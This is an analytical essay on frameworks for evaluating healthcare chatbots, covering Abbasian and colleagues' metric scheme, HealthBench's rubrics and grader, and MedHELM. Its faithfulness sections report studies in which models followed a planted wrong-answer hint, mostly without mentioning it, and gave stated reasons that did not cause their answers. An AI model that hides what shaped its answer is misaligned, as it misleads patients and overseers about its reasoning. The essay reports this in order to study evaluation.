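Perplexity also misses some gains in capability. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not lower perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it as a good candidate for one of several measures. Critics often object that developers keep improving models after pre-training, and Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates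 how much. He compared reasoning models that have downloadable weights and equally good base models. Their scores on an index of benchmark results still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most, if the estimate also holds for closed models such as OpenAI's, which Ivanov considers far from certain.

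## A healthcare scheme with four user-centred groups and nineteen low-level metrics

Google built Meena and LaMDA for general conversation, where a handful of scores covered most of what its researchers wanted to know. A chatbot that gives medical advice can go wrong in more ways. It may give outdated information, use words the patient doesn't understand, or repeat something another patient told it in confidence. *Foundation Metrics for Evaluating Effectiveness of Healthcare Conversations Powered by Generative AI* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2023) gathers such concerns into one scheme. Its main table has columns headed "user-centered" and "low-level". The paper appeared as a preprint in 2023, and npj Digital Medicine published the final version in March 2024.

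Evaluators are meant to talk to a chatbot, score it on each metric from a user's point of view, and put the results on a leaderboard.

| Group | Low-level metrics | What the scoring depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (7) | Intrinsic scores; sensibleness, specificity and interestingness (SSI); robustness; generalisation; conciseness; up-to-dateness; groundedness | Medical domain and task |
| Trustworthiness (4) | Safety and security; privacy; bias; interpretability | Type of user |
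| Empathy (4) | Emotional support; health literacy; fairness; personalisation | Type of user, especially patients |
| Performance (4) | Memory efficiency; number of calculations (FLOP); token limit; number of parameters | Possibly none of these |

The last column refers to what Abbasian and colleagues call confounding variables, conditions that evaluators need to hold fixed for a fair comparison. The user may be a patient, a nurse or a specialist. A doctor may want drug names and doses that would be risky to give an unsupervised patient. The domain may be health in general or one field, such as cancer. The task may be diagnosis, or writing a medical report, where factual reliability matters most. Without these controls, a leaderboard could rank a cancer chatbot for specialists below a general one for patients only because its answers were harder to read.

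Abbasian and colleagues grouped the metrics by which of these variables they depend on. That rule doesn't separate trustworthiness from empathy, since both depend on the user. It is also unclear how the rule applies to performance, because the paper's text suggests that performance may depend on none of the three variables, while a figure caption suggests that it depends on all three.

### Two levels of one hierarchy

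The two columns are levels of one hierarchy rather than rival kinds of measurement, one based on people and the other on computers. Many of the low-level metrics, such as emotional support, need human judgement. "Intrinsic" is only one of the nineteen entries, and Abbasian and colleagues describe SSI, robustness, generalisation and conciseness as extrinsic.

The entries also differ in how much they cover. "Intrinsic" covers fourteen scores, including BLEU and perplexity, whereas the number of parameters is a single value that a developer can look up. Interpretability is listed at the same level as both, but it is a quality that would need its own metric.

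*Framework for Guiding the Development of High-Quality Conversational Agents in Healthcare* (Denecke, 2023) reports that only some of the 24 "metrics" in an earlier list for health chatbots could be measured directly. Task completion rate could be, but accessibility and security could not. Denecke renamed all 24 "categories" and attached measurable items to them. For accessibility, these include readability formulas, which estimate how difficult a text is.

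The performance group is the hardest to justify as user-centred, because users cannot see properties such as a model's parameter count. Abbasian and colleagues name usability and latency (the delay before a reply arrives) as the qualities that matter to users, yet neither is among the nineteen metrics. The four metrics in the group are technical causes of delay, included on the reasoning that smaller models need less memory and computation. Timing the replies would be simpler, and model size is only a rough guide to computation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists an OpenAI model with 117 billion parameters that uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token.

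### Metrics that share their tests

The table lists benchmarks for seventeen of the nineteen metrics, all except the token limit and the number of parameters. The benchmarks listed for different metrics overlap a great deal.

Emotional support and personalisation have exactly the same six entries:

- TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly
- BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes
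- CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity
- RealToxicityPrompts, which gives a model the start of a sentence to see whether it continues abusively
- BOLD, which looks for bias in how a model writes about different groups
- IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative

Safety has the same list except for the film reviews. The first four benchmarks each appear under five metrics in two groups: safety and bias in the trustworthiness group, and emotional support, fairness and personalisation in the empathy group. WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, also appears under five metrics in two groups. Of the thirteen benchmarks listed for groundedness or interpretability, ten are listed for both.

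A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator scores each metric by averaging its benchmarks, and suppose that results on different benchmarks are unrelated and equally spread out. If one metric has m benchmarks, another has n, and they share k, the correlation between the two metrics will be

r = k / √(m · n)

| Pair of metrics | Benchmarks shared | Benchmarks in total | Correlation due to overlap |
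|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support and personalisation | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Safety and emotional support | 5 | 6 | 0.91 |
| Groundedness and interpretability | 10 | 13 | 0.87 |
| Emotional support and fairness | 6 | 12 | 0.71 |
| Bias and personalisation | 4 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Bias and fairness | 4 | 14 | 0.47 |

The real correlations would probably be higher, because a better model tends to do better on most benchmarks. If a chatbot improved on all six benchmarks for emotional support, its personalisation score would rise by the same amount, and these results wouldn't show whether it had become more supportive, more personal or neither. Human raters could judge the same replies separately on each quality, but the distinction would then come from the raters rather than the benchmarks. The raters would also have little evidence to judge from, since a film review contains no patient history for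 the chatbot to take into account.

The overlap would also distort an overall score. Abbasian and colleagues want evaluators to combine the groups into one final score, weighted by what matters most for the task, but they don't give any weights. If an evaluator took a plain average of the seventeen metrics that have benchmarks, the IMDB film reviews would account for about 2.5% of the total, and MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, for about 0.9%.

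Some entries don't suit their metric at all. The only one for privacy is DP-SGD, a method of training models, not a test. The only one for up-to-dateness is WikiFact, which the paper traces to a 2019 study, and a chatbot may lose marks on a fixed list of old facts for knowing that one of them has changed. The entries for health literacy are ParlAI, a software platform for dialogue research, and SuperGLUE. The reference for SuperGLUE leads to a computer-vision paper on matching features between images, presumably because the two works have the same name.

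One of Denecke's readability formulas would be a better start for measuring health literacy, though it wouldn't be enough. Abbasian and colleagues suggest that the public may find "lung disease is dangerous" easier to understand than "pneumonia is hazardous". The first sentence is easier, but it doesn't tell the patient which lung disease is meant.

Abbasian and colleagues warn that existing benchmarks may not suit particular users, domains and tasks, and they call for new ones designed for healthcare. Of the benchmarks they list, only MedQA and DDXPlus, a diagnosis dataset, are specifically medical, and both are in the accuracy group. The column is best read as a list of benchmarks that were available in 2023.

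### Bias and fairness

The scheme puts bias under trustworthiness and fairness under empathy. Abbasian and colleagues define bias as discriminatory treatment in the chatbot's responses, and fairness as consistent quality for users of different races, genders, ages and socioeconomic status. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the problem is what the chatbot says about people or how well it serves the user. A chatbot that tells every user that a certain ethnic group is prone to addiction is biased, even though everyone gets the same answer. Another chatbot might reject such stereotypes but give women worse advice than men about the same chest pain, which would be unfair.

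These faults need different tests. Abbasian and colleagues suggest measuring bias by counting how often a chatbot agrees with stereotyped statements, which would catch only the first chatbot. To catch the second, an evaluator would have to send the same question as different kinds of user and compare the answers. BBQ, which is listed for both metrics, doesn't do this, because its questions are about people in short invented scenes, not the user.

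The paper's definitions of bias and fairness also overlap. Its definition of bias includes disparities by race, gender, age or socioeconomic status, the same four characteristics it uses to define fairness. In its example, a model trained mostly on data from white men gives poor answers to Hispanic women. Bias from the training data causes the unfairness, which is a good reason to assess the two together. It is less clear why fairness belongs under empathy, since a chatbot could treat all users equally and still lack empathy.

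*Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation* (Hua, Xia and colleagues, 2025) combined eleven earlier frameworks, including this one, and created a single heading for "fairness and bias management" alongside safety and privacy.

### Four meanings of interpretability

Writers on chatbots use "interpretability" for at least four things, each of which needs a different kind of test.

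| Meaning | Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Can the user follow the explanation? | See what users understand or decide after reading it |
| Traceability | Can a developer trace the answer to rules, data or parts of the system? | Inspect the system |
| Faithfulness | Did the stated reasons lead to the answer? | Change or remove a reason and see whether the answer changes |
| Reasoning ability | Can the chatbot solve the problem? | Set it problems and mark the answers |

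*Foundation Metrics for Evaluating Effectiveness of Healthcare Conversations Powered by Generative AI* draws on all four to some degree. In a table, it defines the metric by whether users can interpret a response, and it adds in the text that a patient and a nurse may need different explanations. But the text also mentions understanding the reasoning behind a recommendation, tracing behaviour to rules, algorithms or data sources, and assessing the chatbot's ability to reason.

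*The five Is* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2021), which the paper cites for this metric, uses "interpretability" only for traceability, meaning that designers can see how a system works. It treats the "inherent capability to explain", which benefits users, as separate. Hua and colleagues make a similar distinction but swap the terms, using "interpretability" for clarity to users and "explainability" for the internal mechanism.

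Wahde and Virgolin illustrate faithful explanation with a program that answers questions by running a series of simple steps and then explains itself by listing them. To find the second-largest city in France, it collects all the French cities, sorts them by population in ascending order and takes the second one. That would give the second-smallest city. The mistake seems to be accidental, but it supports their case for such explanations, because anyone who reads the steps can spot it.

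A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the answer.

None of the twelve benchmarks listed for interpretability would reveal this. They include HumanEval and APPS, which test programming, GSM8K and MATH, which contain maths problems, and Dyck, which tests closing brackets in the right order. They are scored by checking the final answer or running the program, so a model that gave a correct answer without explanation would get full marks. They measure reasoning ability, which probably helps a chatbot explain itself but doesn't ensure that it will.

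### Whether the stated reasons lead to the answer

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) have since tested faithfulness directly on medical questions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, they gave six models 150 MedQA questions and asked each model to name the main clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed these concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

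Accuracy poorly predicted the share of a model's named concepts that made a difference. MiniMax-M2.5 answered 83% of the questions correctly, but only 13% of the concepts it named made a difference. A version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 82% correctly, and 33% of its concepts made a difference. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts that either cited.

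The 23.3% probably overstates the problem. Several clues in a case often point to the same diagnosis, and a doctor who cited five of them wouldn't change the diagnosis just because one was missing. This may also explain why removing a concept changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21% against 40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards, but a well-supported answer should also be less likely to change than a guess. Unstable models may score too well, since their answers sometimes change no matter what is removed. Bolla and colleagues found higher scores where a model's answers varied more between runs, and they stress that their test shows how outputs respond, not what happens inside the model.

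Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models got 86% to 92% of 100 MedQA questions right, and blanking out the part of the question behind one reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. The same objection applies to this test, but another of their experiments is harder to explain away. They added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Following the hint may be reasonable if the user seems to know the answer, but it is unreasonable to present the result as independent medical reasoning. A patient who had typed in a mistaken suspicion could take the reply as confirmation.

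The user may also see less than the model wrote, because products often hide or shorten the reasoning before the answer. Young gave twelve models with downloadable weights hints on 498 multiple-choice questions about general and scientific subjects. When a hint changed the answer, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The 87.5% figure may be too high, because a keyword search can't distinguish a passing mention of the hint from an admission that it was decisive.

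Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it does say. In their experiments on small models, many explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Replacing the explanation with three dots sometimes changed the answer, which suggests that the explanation had contributed to it. They also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of sixteen attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting or metadata.

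This is a good argument against treating every omission as a false explanation, and it gives developers a reason to keep studying what models write. It helps a patient much less, because the patient normally sees one explanation and can't tell what is missing.

Evaluators therefore can't infer faithfulness from other scores. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an answer can be correct and complete even though the stated reasoning didn't cause it, so the only way to test faithfulness is to intervene and see what changes. Clarity has to be tested with users. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, examines how different formats of explanation affect physicians' decisions. This test is closer to the definition of the clarity metric than any of the twelve benchmarks.

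### Correlations within and between the groups

Abbasian and colleagues expect many of the nineteen metrics to be correlated. Within the accuracy group, they argue that up-to-dateness should improve groundedness, because current information makes answers more factual. They expect some conflict between groups, because empathy often requires personalisation, which may compromise privacy and lead to biased answers. They also think the number of parameters could improve or worsen results in the other groups.

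These are reasonable conjectures, but the paper has no scores to test them. Some are also less simple than they look. For example, an answer based on a withdrawn guideline can have a reliable source and still be out of date. The LaMDA experiments had already shown that a larger model could be better grounded without being much safer.

The personalisation and bias metrics share four of the listed benchmarks, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together. If a chatbot became more biased as it learned about its users, the results might not show the trade-off.

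One alternative is to have people rate each quality separately. In *Evaluation of performance of generative large language models for stroke care*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) had clinicians score answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Ultra 1.0 for accuracy, hallucination (made-up content), specificity, empathy and actionability. On stroke prevention, GPT-4o had the highest score for accuracy, at 66.7, and the lowest for hallucination, at 27.8, where a higher score means fewer hallucinations. Abbasian and colleagues would group both under accuracy, and averaging them would hide the difference.

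The evidence that GPT-4o's accuracy and hallucination scores really diverge is weaker than it seems. Its lead in accuracy was statistically significant only against Claude, and only for prevention and recovery, while its poor hallucination score was significant only for treatment. All three models also scored far worse on hallucination than on accuracy, so some clinicians may have read the hallucination scale backwards. If they did, GPT-4o may have been both the most accurate model and the one that hallucinated least.

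### Use as a checklist, and later frameworks

The scheme works better as a checklist than as a scoring system. When Abbasian and colleagues wrote it, developers mostly compared conversational models using scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which don't measure privacy or whether a patient can understand the answer. A checklist can prompt evaluators to consider both, even if it doesn't measure them well. Overlapping metrics are also less of a problem in a checklist, where they only waste a little time, than in a total score, where they count the same thing twice.

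Some later projects have used the scheme in this way. *Critical conversations*, a 2025 paper on a chatbot for children's intensive care, uses the confounding variables to plan an evaluation in which the users are patients and their families and the task is to take a medical history. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*, which describes an assistant for patients recovering from surgery, cites the scheme as a reason to combine automated scoring with review by three physicians.

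*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) used the four groups to check six studies of digital scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Of the 24 combinations of study and group, it marked 21 "Not considered", including every one for empathy and performance. The checklist helped identify gaps in the research, but empathy is less relevant to scribes because they have little occasion to comfort anyone.

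The three remaining entries were harder to classify. In one study, clinicians complained that a scribe "inserted odd things" and called a patient's wife "the adult female in the room". Kanaparthy and colleagues put these remarks under interpretability in this scheme and under fabrication in another framework, QUEST. The description of the wife fits neither heading, since it was clear and apparently true. In another study, reviewers rated notes for accuracy and freedom from bias. Both ratings appear under trustworthiness, but the study's accuracy entry is "Not considered". The footnotes also expand SSI, which stands for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness in the scheme, as "surgical site infection".

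Later frameworks have tried to make the list either shorter or more complete. *Bridging the gap*, published in 2025, argues that the scheme is too comprehensive to be practical in clinics. It offers five points under the mnemonic ACUTE: accuracy, consistency, semantically unaltered, traceable and ethical. Five points are easier to remember than nineteen, but ACUTE has no separate point for empathy or for whether the patient can understand the answer.

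By contrast, the framework by Hua and colleagues has 271 questions under three broad domains, which are divided into 18 headings and 60 subheadings. It groups empathy with humour and a consistent persona under "personalized engagement". It places conciseness under efficiency, whereas the four-group scheme places it under accuracy. It also has a separate place for response time, but not for the number of parameters.

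Hua and colleagues also arrange the domains as a pyramid, with safety, privacy and fairness at the base, and suggest that evaluators probably don't need to go further if a chatbot fails at any level. Good engagement therefore can't make up for a privacy failure, although it could in a weighted total. They don't assign scores to the questions, because a patient choosing a chatbot and a developer building one will care about different things. They haven't yet tested the framework in practice.

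## HealthBench: five quality axes in one score

The 2023 healthcare scheme named qualities to assess but left evaluators to find suitable tests and weights. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, includes both tests and weights. A model receives a health conversation that ends with a user's message and writes one reply. A second model grades the reply using a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation, which lists criteria and the points attached to each. The result is a single score, which evaluators can also break down by five "axes" of quality.

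### How OpenAI built the benchmark

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations came from models and others from people trying to make models fail. The users in the conversations are members of the public or clinicians.

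Each conversation has one of seven themes, such as global health (22% of conversations), responding under uncertainty (21%) and emergency referrals (10%). The theme describes the situation, while each criterion checks one quality, or axis, of the response. The shares in the table come from the documentation for a public version of the software (Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*), and the definitions come from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation, so the last column shows how 11 criteria would divide among the axes in a conversation with the average mix.

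| Axis | What its criteria check | Share of criteria | Out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the reply include everything important? | 39% | 4.3 |
| Accuracy | Are the facts right, and does the reply admit uncertainty? | 33% | 3.6 |
| Context awareness | Does it suit the user's role and region, and ask for missing details? | 16% | 1.8 |
| Communication quality | Is it clear, well organised and at the right technical level? | 8% | 0.9 |
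| Instruction following | Does it do what the user asked, within the limits of safety? | 4% | 0.4 |

In HealthBench, the axes are user-centred dimensions, the criteria are low-level metrics, and the points link the two. PARADISE derived its weights from users' satisfaction, but HealthBench had physicians set the points by hand for each conversation. An axis's influence on the total therefore depends on how many criteria it has and how many points they carry. If all criteria carried equal points, a model that went from meeting half of the completeness criteria to meeting all of them would gain about 20 points out of 100, while the same improvement in communication would add 4.

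BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios* reports that completeness is the axis most correlated with the overall score. Some of that correlation is automatic, because nearly 40% of the criteria that make up the score measure completeness.

### The scoring rule

Criteria carry between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is

Score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

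Suppose a user writes that one calf has been swollen and painful since a long flight two days ago. The likely cause is a blood clot. The reply should ask whether the user is short of breath, because part of a clot can travel to the lungs, and it would be dangerous to say that the leg can wait for a routine appointment. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
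|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | +7 | Met | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +5 | Met | | Met |
| Asks about breathlessness | +8 | | | Met |
| Wrongly dismisses an emergency | −9 | Met | | Met |
| **Total out of 20** | | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| **Score** | | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Reply A is clear and names the clot, but it tells the user to wait, so it scores less than Reply B, which only names the clot in medical jargon. The penalty works as intended there, but Reply C gives the same dangerous advice as Reply A and beats both because it also asks a good question. *ClinConsensus* calls this scoring compensatory, since strengths in one place make up for faults in another. Its benchmark of Chinese medical cases uses thresholds instead. Reply C would fail at the base of the pyramid that Hua and colleagues proposed.

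A penalty also matters less in a longer rubric. Losing 10 points takes away half of the total when the positive criteria add up to 20, but only a fifth when they add up to 50. Physicians can offset this by counting a failure twice, as in a rubric that Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce, where a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. A reply earns 10 points if its first two sentences tell the clinician to call for help, and loses 10 if it never does. It earns 7 for advising fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. A reply that got the treatment right but never mentioned calling for help would score (7 + 8 − 10) / 25, or 0.20. The actual reply, from a medical assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues developed, also left out the dose and scored −0.12.

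Single replies can have negative scores, but the final average can't go below 0. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode mistakenly adds the penalties to the denominator as positive numbers. Under that rule, a perfect reply about the swollen calf would score only 20/29, or 0.69.

### Safety has no axis

Safety has no axis of its own and enters the score through penalties and the 482 conversations about emergency referrals. A false reassurance may count against accuracy, a missing referral against completeness, and a missing question against context awareness. Evaluators can report results for the emergency theme separately, but it covers under a tenth of the conversations, and replies in it also earn points for things unrelated to the emergency. Inspect Evals' documentation tags two criteria in its invented example as "safety", although safety is not among the five axes it lists. Privacy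 and fairness, which the 2023 scheme listed as metrics, have no axes either.

OpenAI also measured the worst of several replies to the same question. TechRound, a business news site, reports that when OpenAI asked a model the same question 16 times, the lowest score could be a third below the average. Suppose 15 of 16 replies about the calf name the clot in plain language (0.60) and one adds that it can wait (0.15). The average is 0.57, close to the 0.60 that 16 safe replies would get, while the worst-of-16 score is 0.15. Rare bad replies matter a lot in a service with millions of users. But the measure uses the same compensatory score, so a low result could come from a harmless reply that left a lot out.

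### How well the grader agrees with physicians

The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI checked its decisions by having physicians judge replies on 34 "consensus" criteria, which describe important behaviours that physicians had agreed on. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports the result as a macro F1 of 0.709.

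F1 combines precision and recall, as ROUGE-L does. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would therefore agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

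Agreement between physicians' own grades ranged from a macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, at least on the consensus criteria. The thousands of criteria written for single conversations may be easier to grade, since checking whether a reply mentions fluids, for example, takes little judgement.

In HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*, Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, raised a different concern, that the grader may miss errors it shares with the model it is grading. This risk is smaller where the rubric spells out what the reply should contain than for a criterion such as "fabricates additional clinical information", where the grader must rely on its own medical knowledge.

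The choice of grader also affects scores. Inspect Evals ran 250 conversations from the hard set with a smaller grader, GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.21, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper, and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.18 instead of 0.08. On the consensus set, the same models' error rates roughly doubled. A less accurate grader would produce this pattern, since mistakes raise low scores and lower high ones, but differences in model versions and settings may also have contributed.

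### Why physicians disagree

OpenAI published the physicians' individual verdicts, and Borgohain and Mariathas used them to look for the sources of disagreement. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Almost every case had only two physicians, so most disagreements were ties.

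The analysis first split the variance in the verdicts by source. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, which means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than average. Neither source accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

That remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, where both physicians agreed that one reply met a criterion and another didn't. The two are combined because the statistical model had no separate term for the case, but their shares can be roughly estimated. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the two verdicts on a case have a variance of 0.5 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases, so the average is 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.18.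 The rest of the remainder, a little under a quarter of the total variance, comes from real differences between replies judged on the same criterion.

Borgohain and Mariathas then added HealthBench's labels to see whether they reduced the remainder, but it hardly changed. The criterion's share fell from 15.8% to 14.1% with the axis labels, and to 10.5% when they also added the theme and category labels.

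This result is weak evidence against the axes, because the method could hardly have produced any other. Each criterion belongs to one axis, so all the cases judged on a criterion have the same axis label. The label can help explain why some criteria are harder to meet than others, but once the analysis accounts for the criterion, the label can't explain why two cases judged on the same criterion turned out differently.

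The result means that developers can't use the axes to predict which replies physicians will dispute, but it doesn't show whether the axes measure five separate qualities. Researchers could test this by checking whether scores on different axes vary independently, or by asking physicians to sort unlabelled criteria into the five groups.

Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement among physicians. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, so physicians can apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question. Missing information still accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, because most cases were undisputed even in those conversations. Emergency referrals, where much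 of the safety testing takes place, had a disagreement rate of 25.8%, slightly above average.

These disagreements matter more for judging a single reply, whose score may depend on who graded it, than for comparing models, whose scores are averages over 5,000 conversations. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

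### Guidelines or expert opinion

Physicians could agree completely and still be wrong. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion may build regional biases and individual habits into the rubrics. They expect the problem to be worst in poorer countries, because the benchmark has little on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may not match local guidelines. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, with exceptions for local circumstances. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a guideline-based benchmark, adds that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting one criterion more than another.

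The small share of variance due to individual physicians doesn't address this criticism, because it reflects differences among the people who applied the criteria, after the rubric's writers had decided what to reward. Two graders could agree perfectly that a reply contains the advice required by the rubric, even if that advice is out of date.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compares guidelines with the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark for clinicians' questions. Of these criteria, 150 had no medical content and concerned matters such as formatting or asking for context. Guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 (89%) and contradicted 28 (3%). For the rest, the guideline either didn't cover the point or stated that evidence or consensus was lacking. A language model matched the criteria to guidelines, and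 the paper lowers its estimate of supported criteria to 86% to allow for errors.

Conflicts therefore seem uncommon in the newer benchmark, though the original HealthBench could be different. The 150 non-medical criteria also show a limit of the proposal, because a guideline can specify a dose but is less likely to settle whether an explanation is clear or how many questions a worried patient should have to answer.

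*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) puts much of the proposal into practice. It links each criterion that contains a medical claim to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 documents, so anyone who disputes a mark can look up the passage behind it. It ranks guidelines above consensus statements and textbooks.

### Model and clinician graders in MedHELM

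Under a tenth of HealthBench's conversations involve writing clinical notes or similar work with health data. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) was designed to cover everyday hospital work more fully, including tasks such as assigning billing codes. It groups 121 tasks into 22 subcategories and five categories, and uses 35 benchmarks to cover them. The researchers also tested their categories by asking 29 clinicians to assign each subcategory to a category, and 96.7% of the answers matched the intended one. A similar test would be useful for HealthBench's axes.

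For tasks without a fixed answer, a jury of three models rates each reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings. To validate the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 replies on the same scales. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree completely. BERTScore uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words in a reply with those in a reference.

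| Comparison | All 56 replies | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury and clinicians | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L and clinicians | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore and clinicians | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Clinicians with one another | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury can stand in for clinicians, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion with much confidence. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 is 0.10 to 0.69, which includes every other figure in that column. On clinical notes the jury did worse than ROUGE-L, and on answers to patients it did slightly worse than BERTScore.

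The comparison with clinicians also favours the jury, because the team compared the jury with the clinicians' average rating but compared the clinicians with one another in pairs. An average varies less than one person's rating, so a fairer test would have compared each clinician with the average of the others.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the version published in Nature Medicine, has 37 benchmarks and reports the judges' average ratings for each quality. Clarity averaged 4.7 to 5.0 depending on the judge, and completeness 3.4 to 3.8. Clarity makes up a third of the score, but it can do little to separate good replies from bad ones because nearly every reply gets close to full marks. Communication quality also has little influence in HealthBench, but there the reason is that few criteria measure it.

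### Long replies and later scores

Bedi and colleagues also object that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, risk-averse replies. A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria, and few rubrics penalise length enough to offset this. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 0.13, below the 0.16 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The physicians more likely scored low because their replies were short than because they lacked medical knowledge.

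OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), replies of 2,000 characters keep their score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. OpenAI estimated the size of the correction by running its models at different verbosity levels. The table shows adjusted scores out of 100, with unadjusted scores in brackets.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Correction per 500 characters |
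|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 (50.9) | 55.0 (52.1) | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 (21.3) | 31.4 (27.1) | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 (94.6) | 95.5 (95.3) | 0.20 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 (40.7) | 54.0 (56.6) | 1.47 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's replies on HealthBench averaged 1,514 characters. This is below the neutral length of 2,000, so the length correction added 2.9 points to its score. Its gain over GPT-5.5 Instant was 3.6 points with the correction and 1.2 without it. On HealthBench Professional, the correction barely changed the gain. The correction makes sense if shorter replies are easier to use, but it gives the same bonus to a concise reply and to one that is short because it left out a warning.

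It also complicates comparisons over time. An earlier OpenAI chart shows unadjusted HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o, 41.8 for o1 and 59.8 for o3, so o3, a 2025 model, appears to beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 52.1. If o3's replies averaged about 2,800 characters, the correction would lower its score to the same 55.0. The models may also have used different amounts of reasoning.

OpenAI has also compared replies directly. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and other physicians compared these with replies from models. Across 3,500 reviewed replies, the reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on qualities including accuracy, communication and helpfulness for health decisions. This suggests that the models' lead over physicians isn't due only to the rubrics, although the reviewers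 were again physicians, and a patient might have preferred a different reply.

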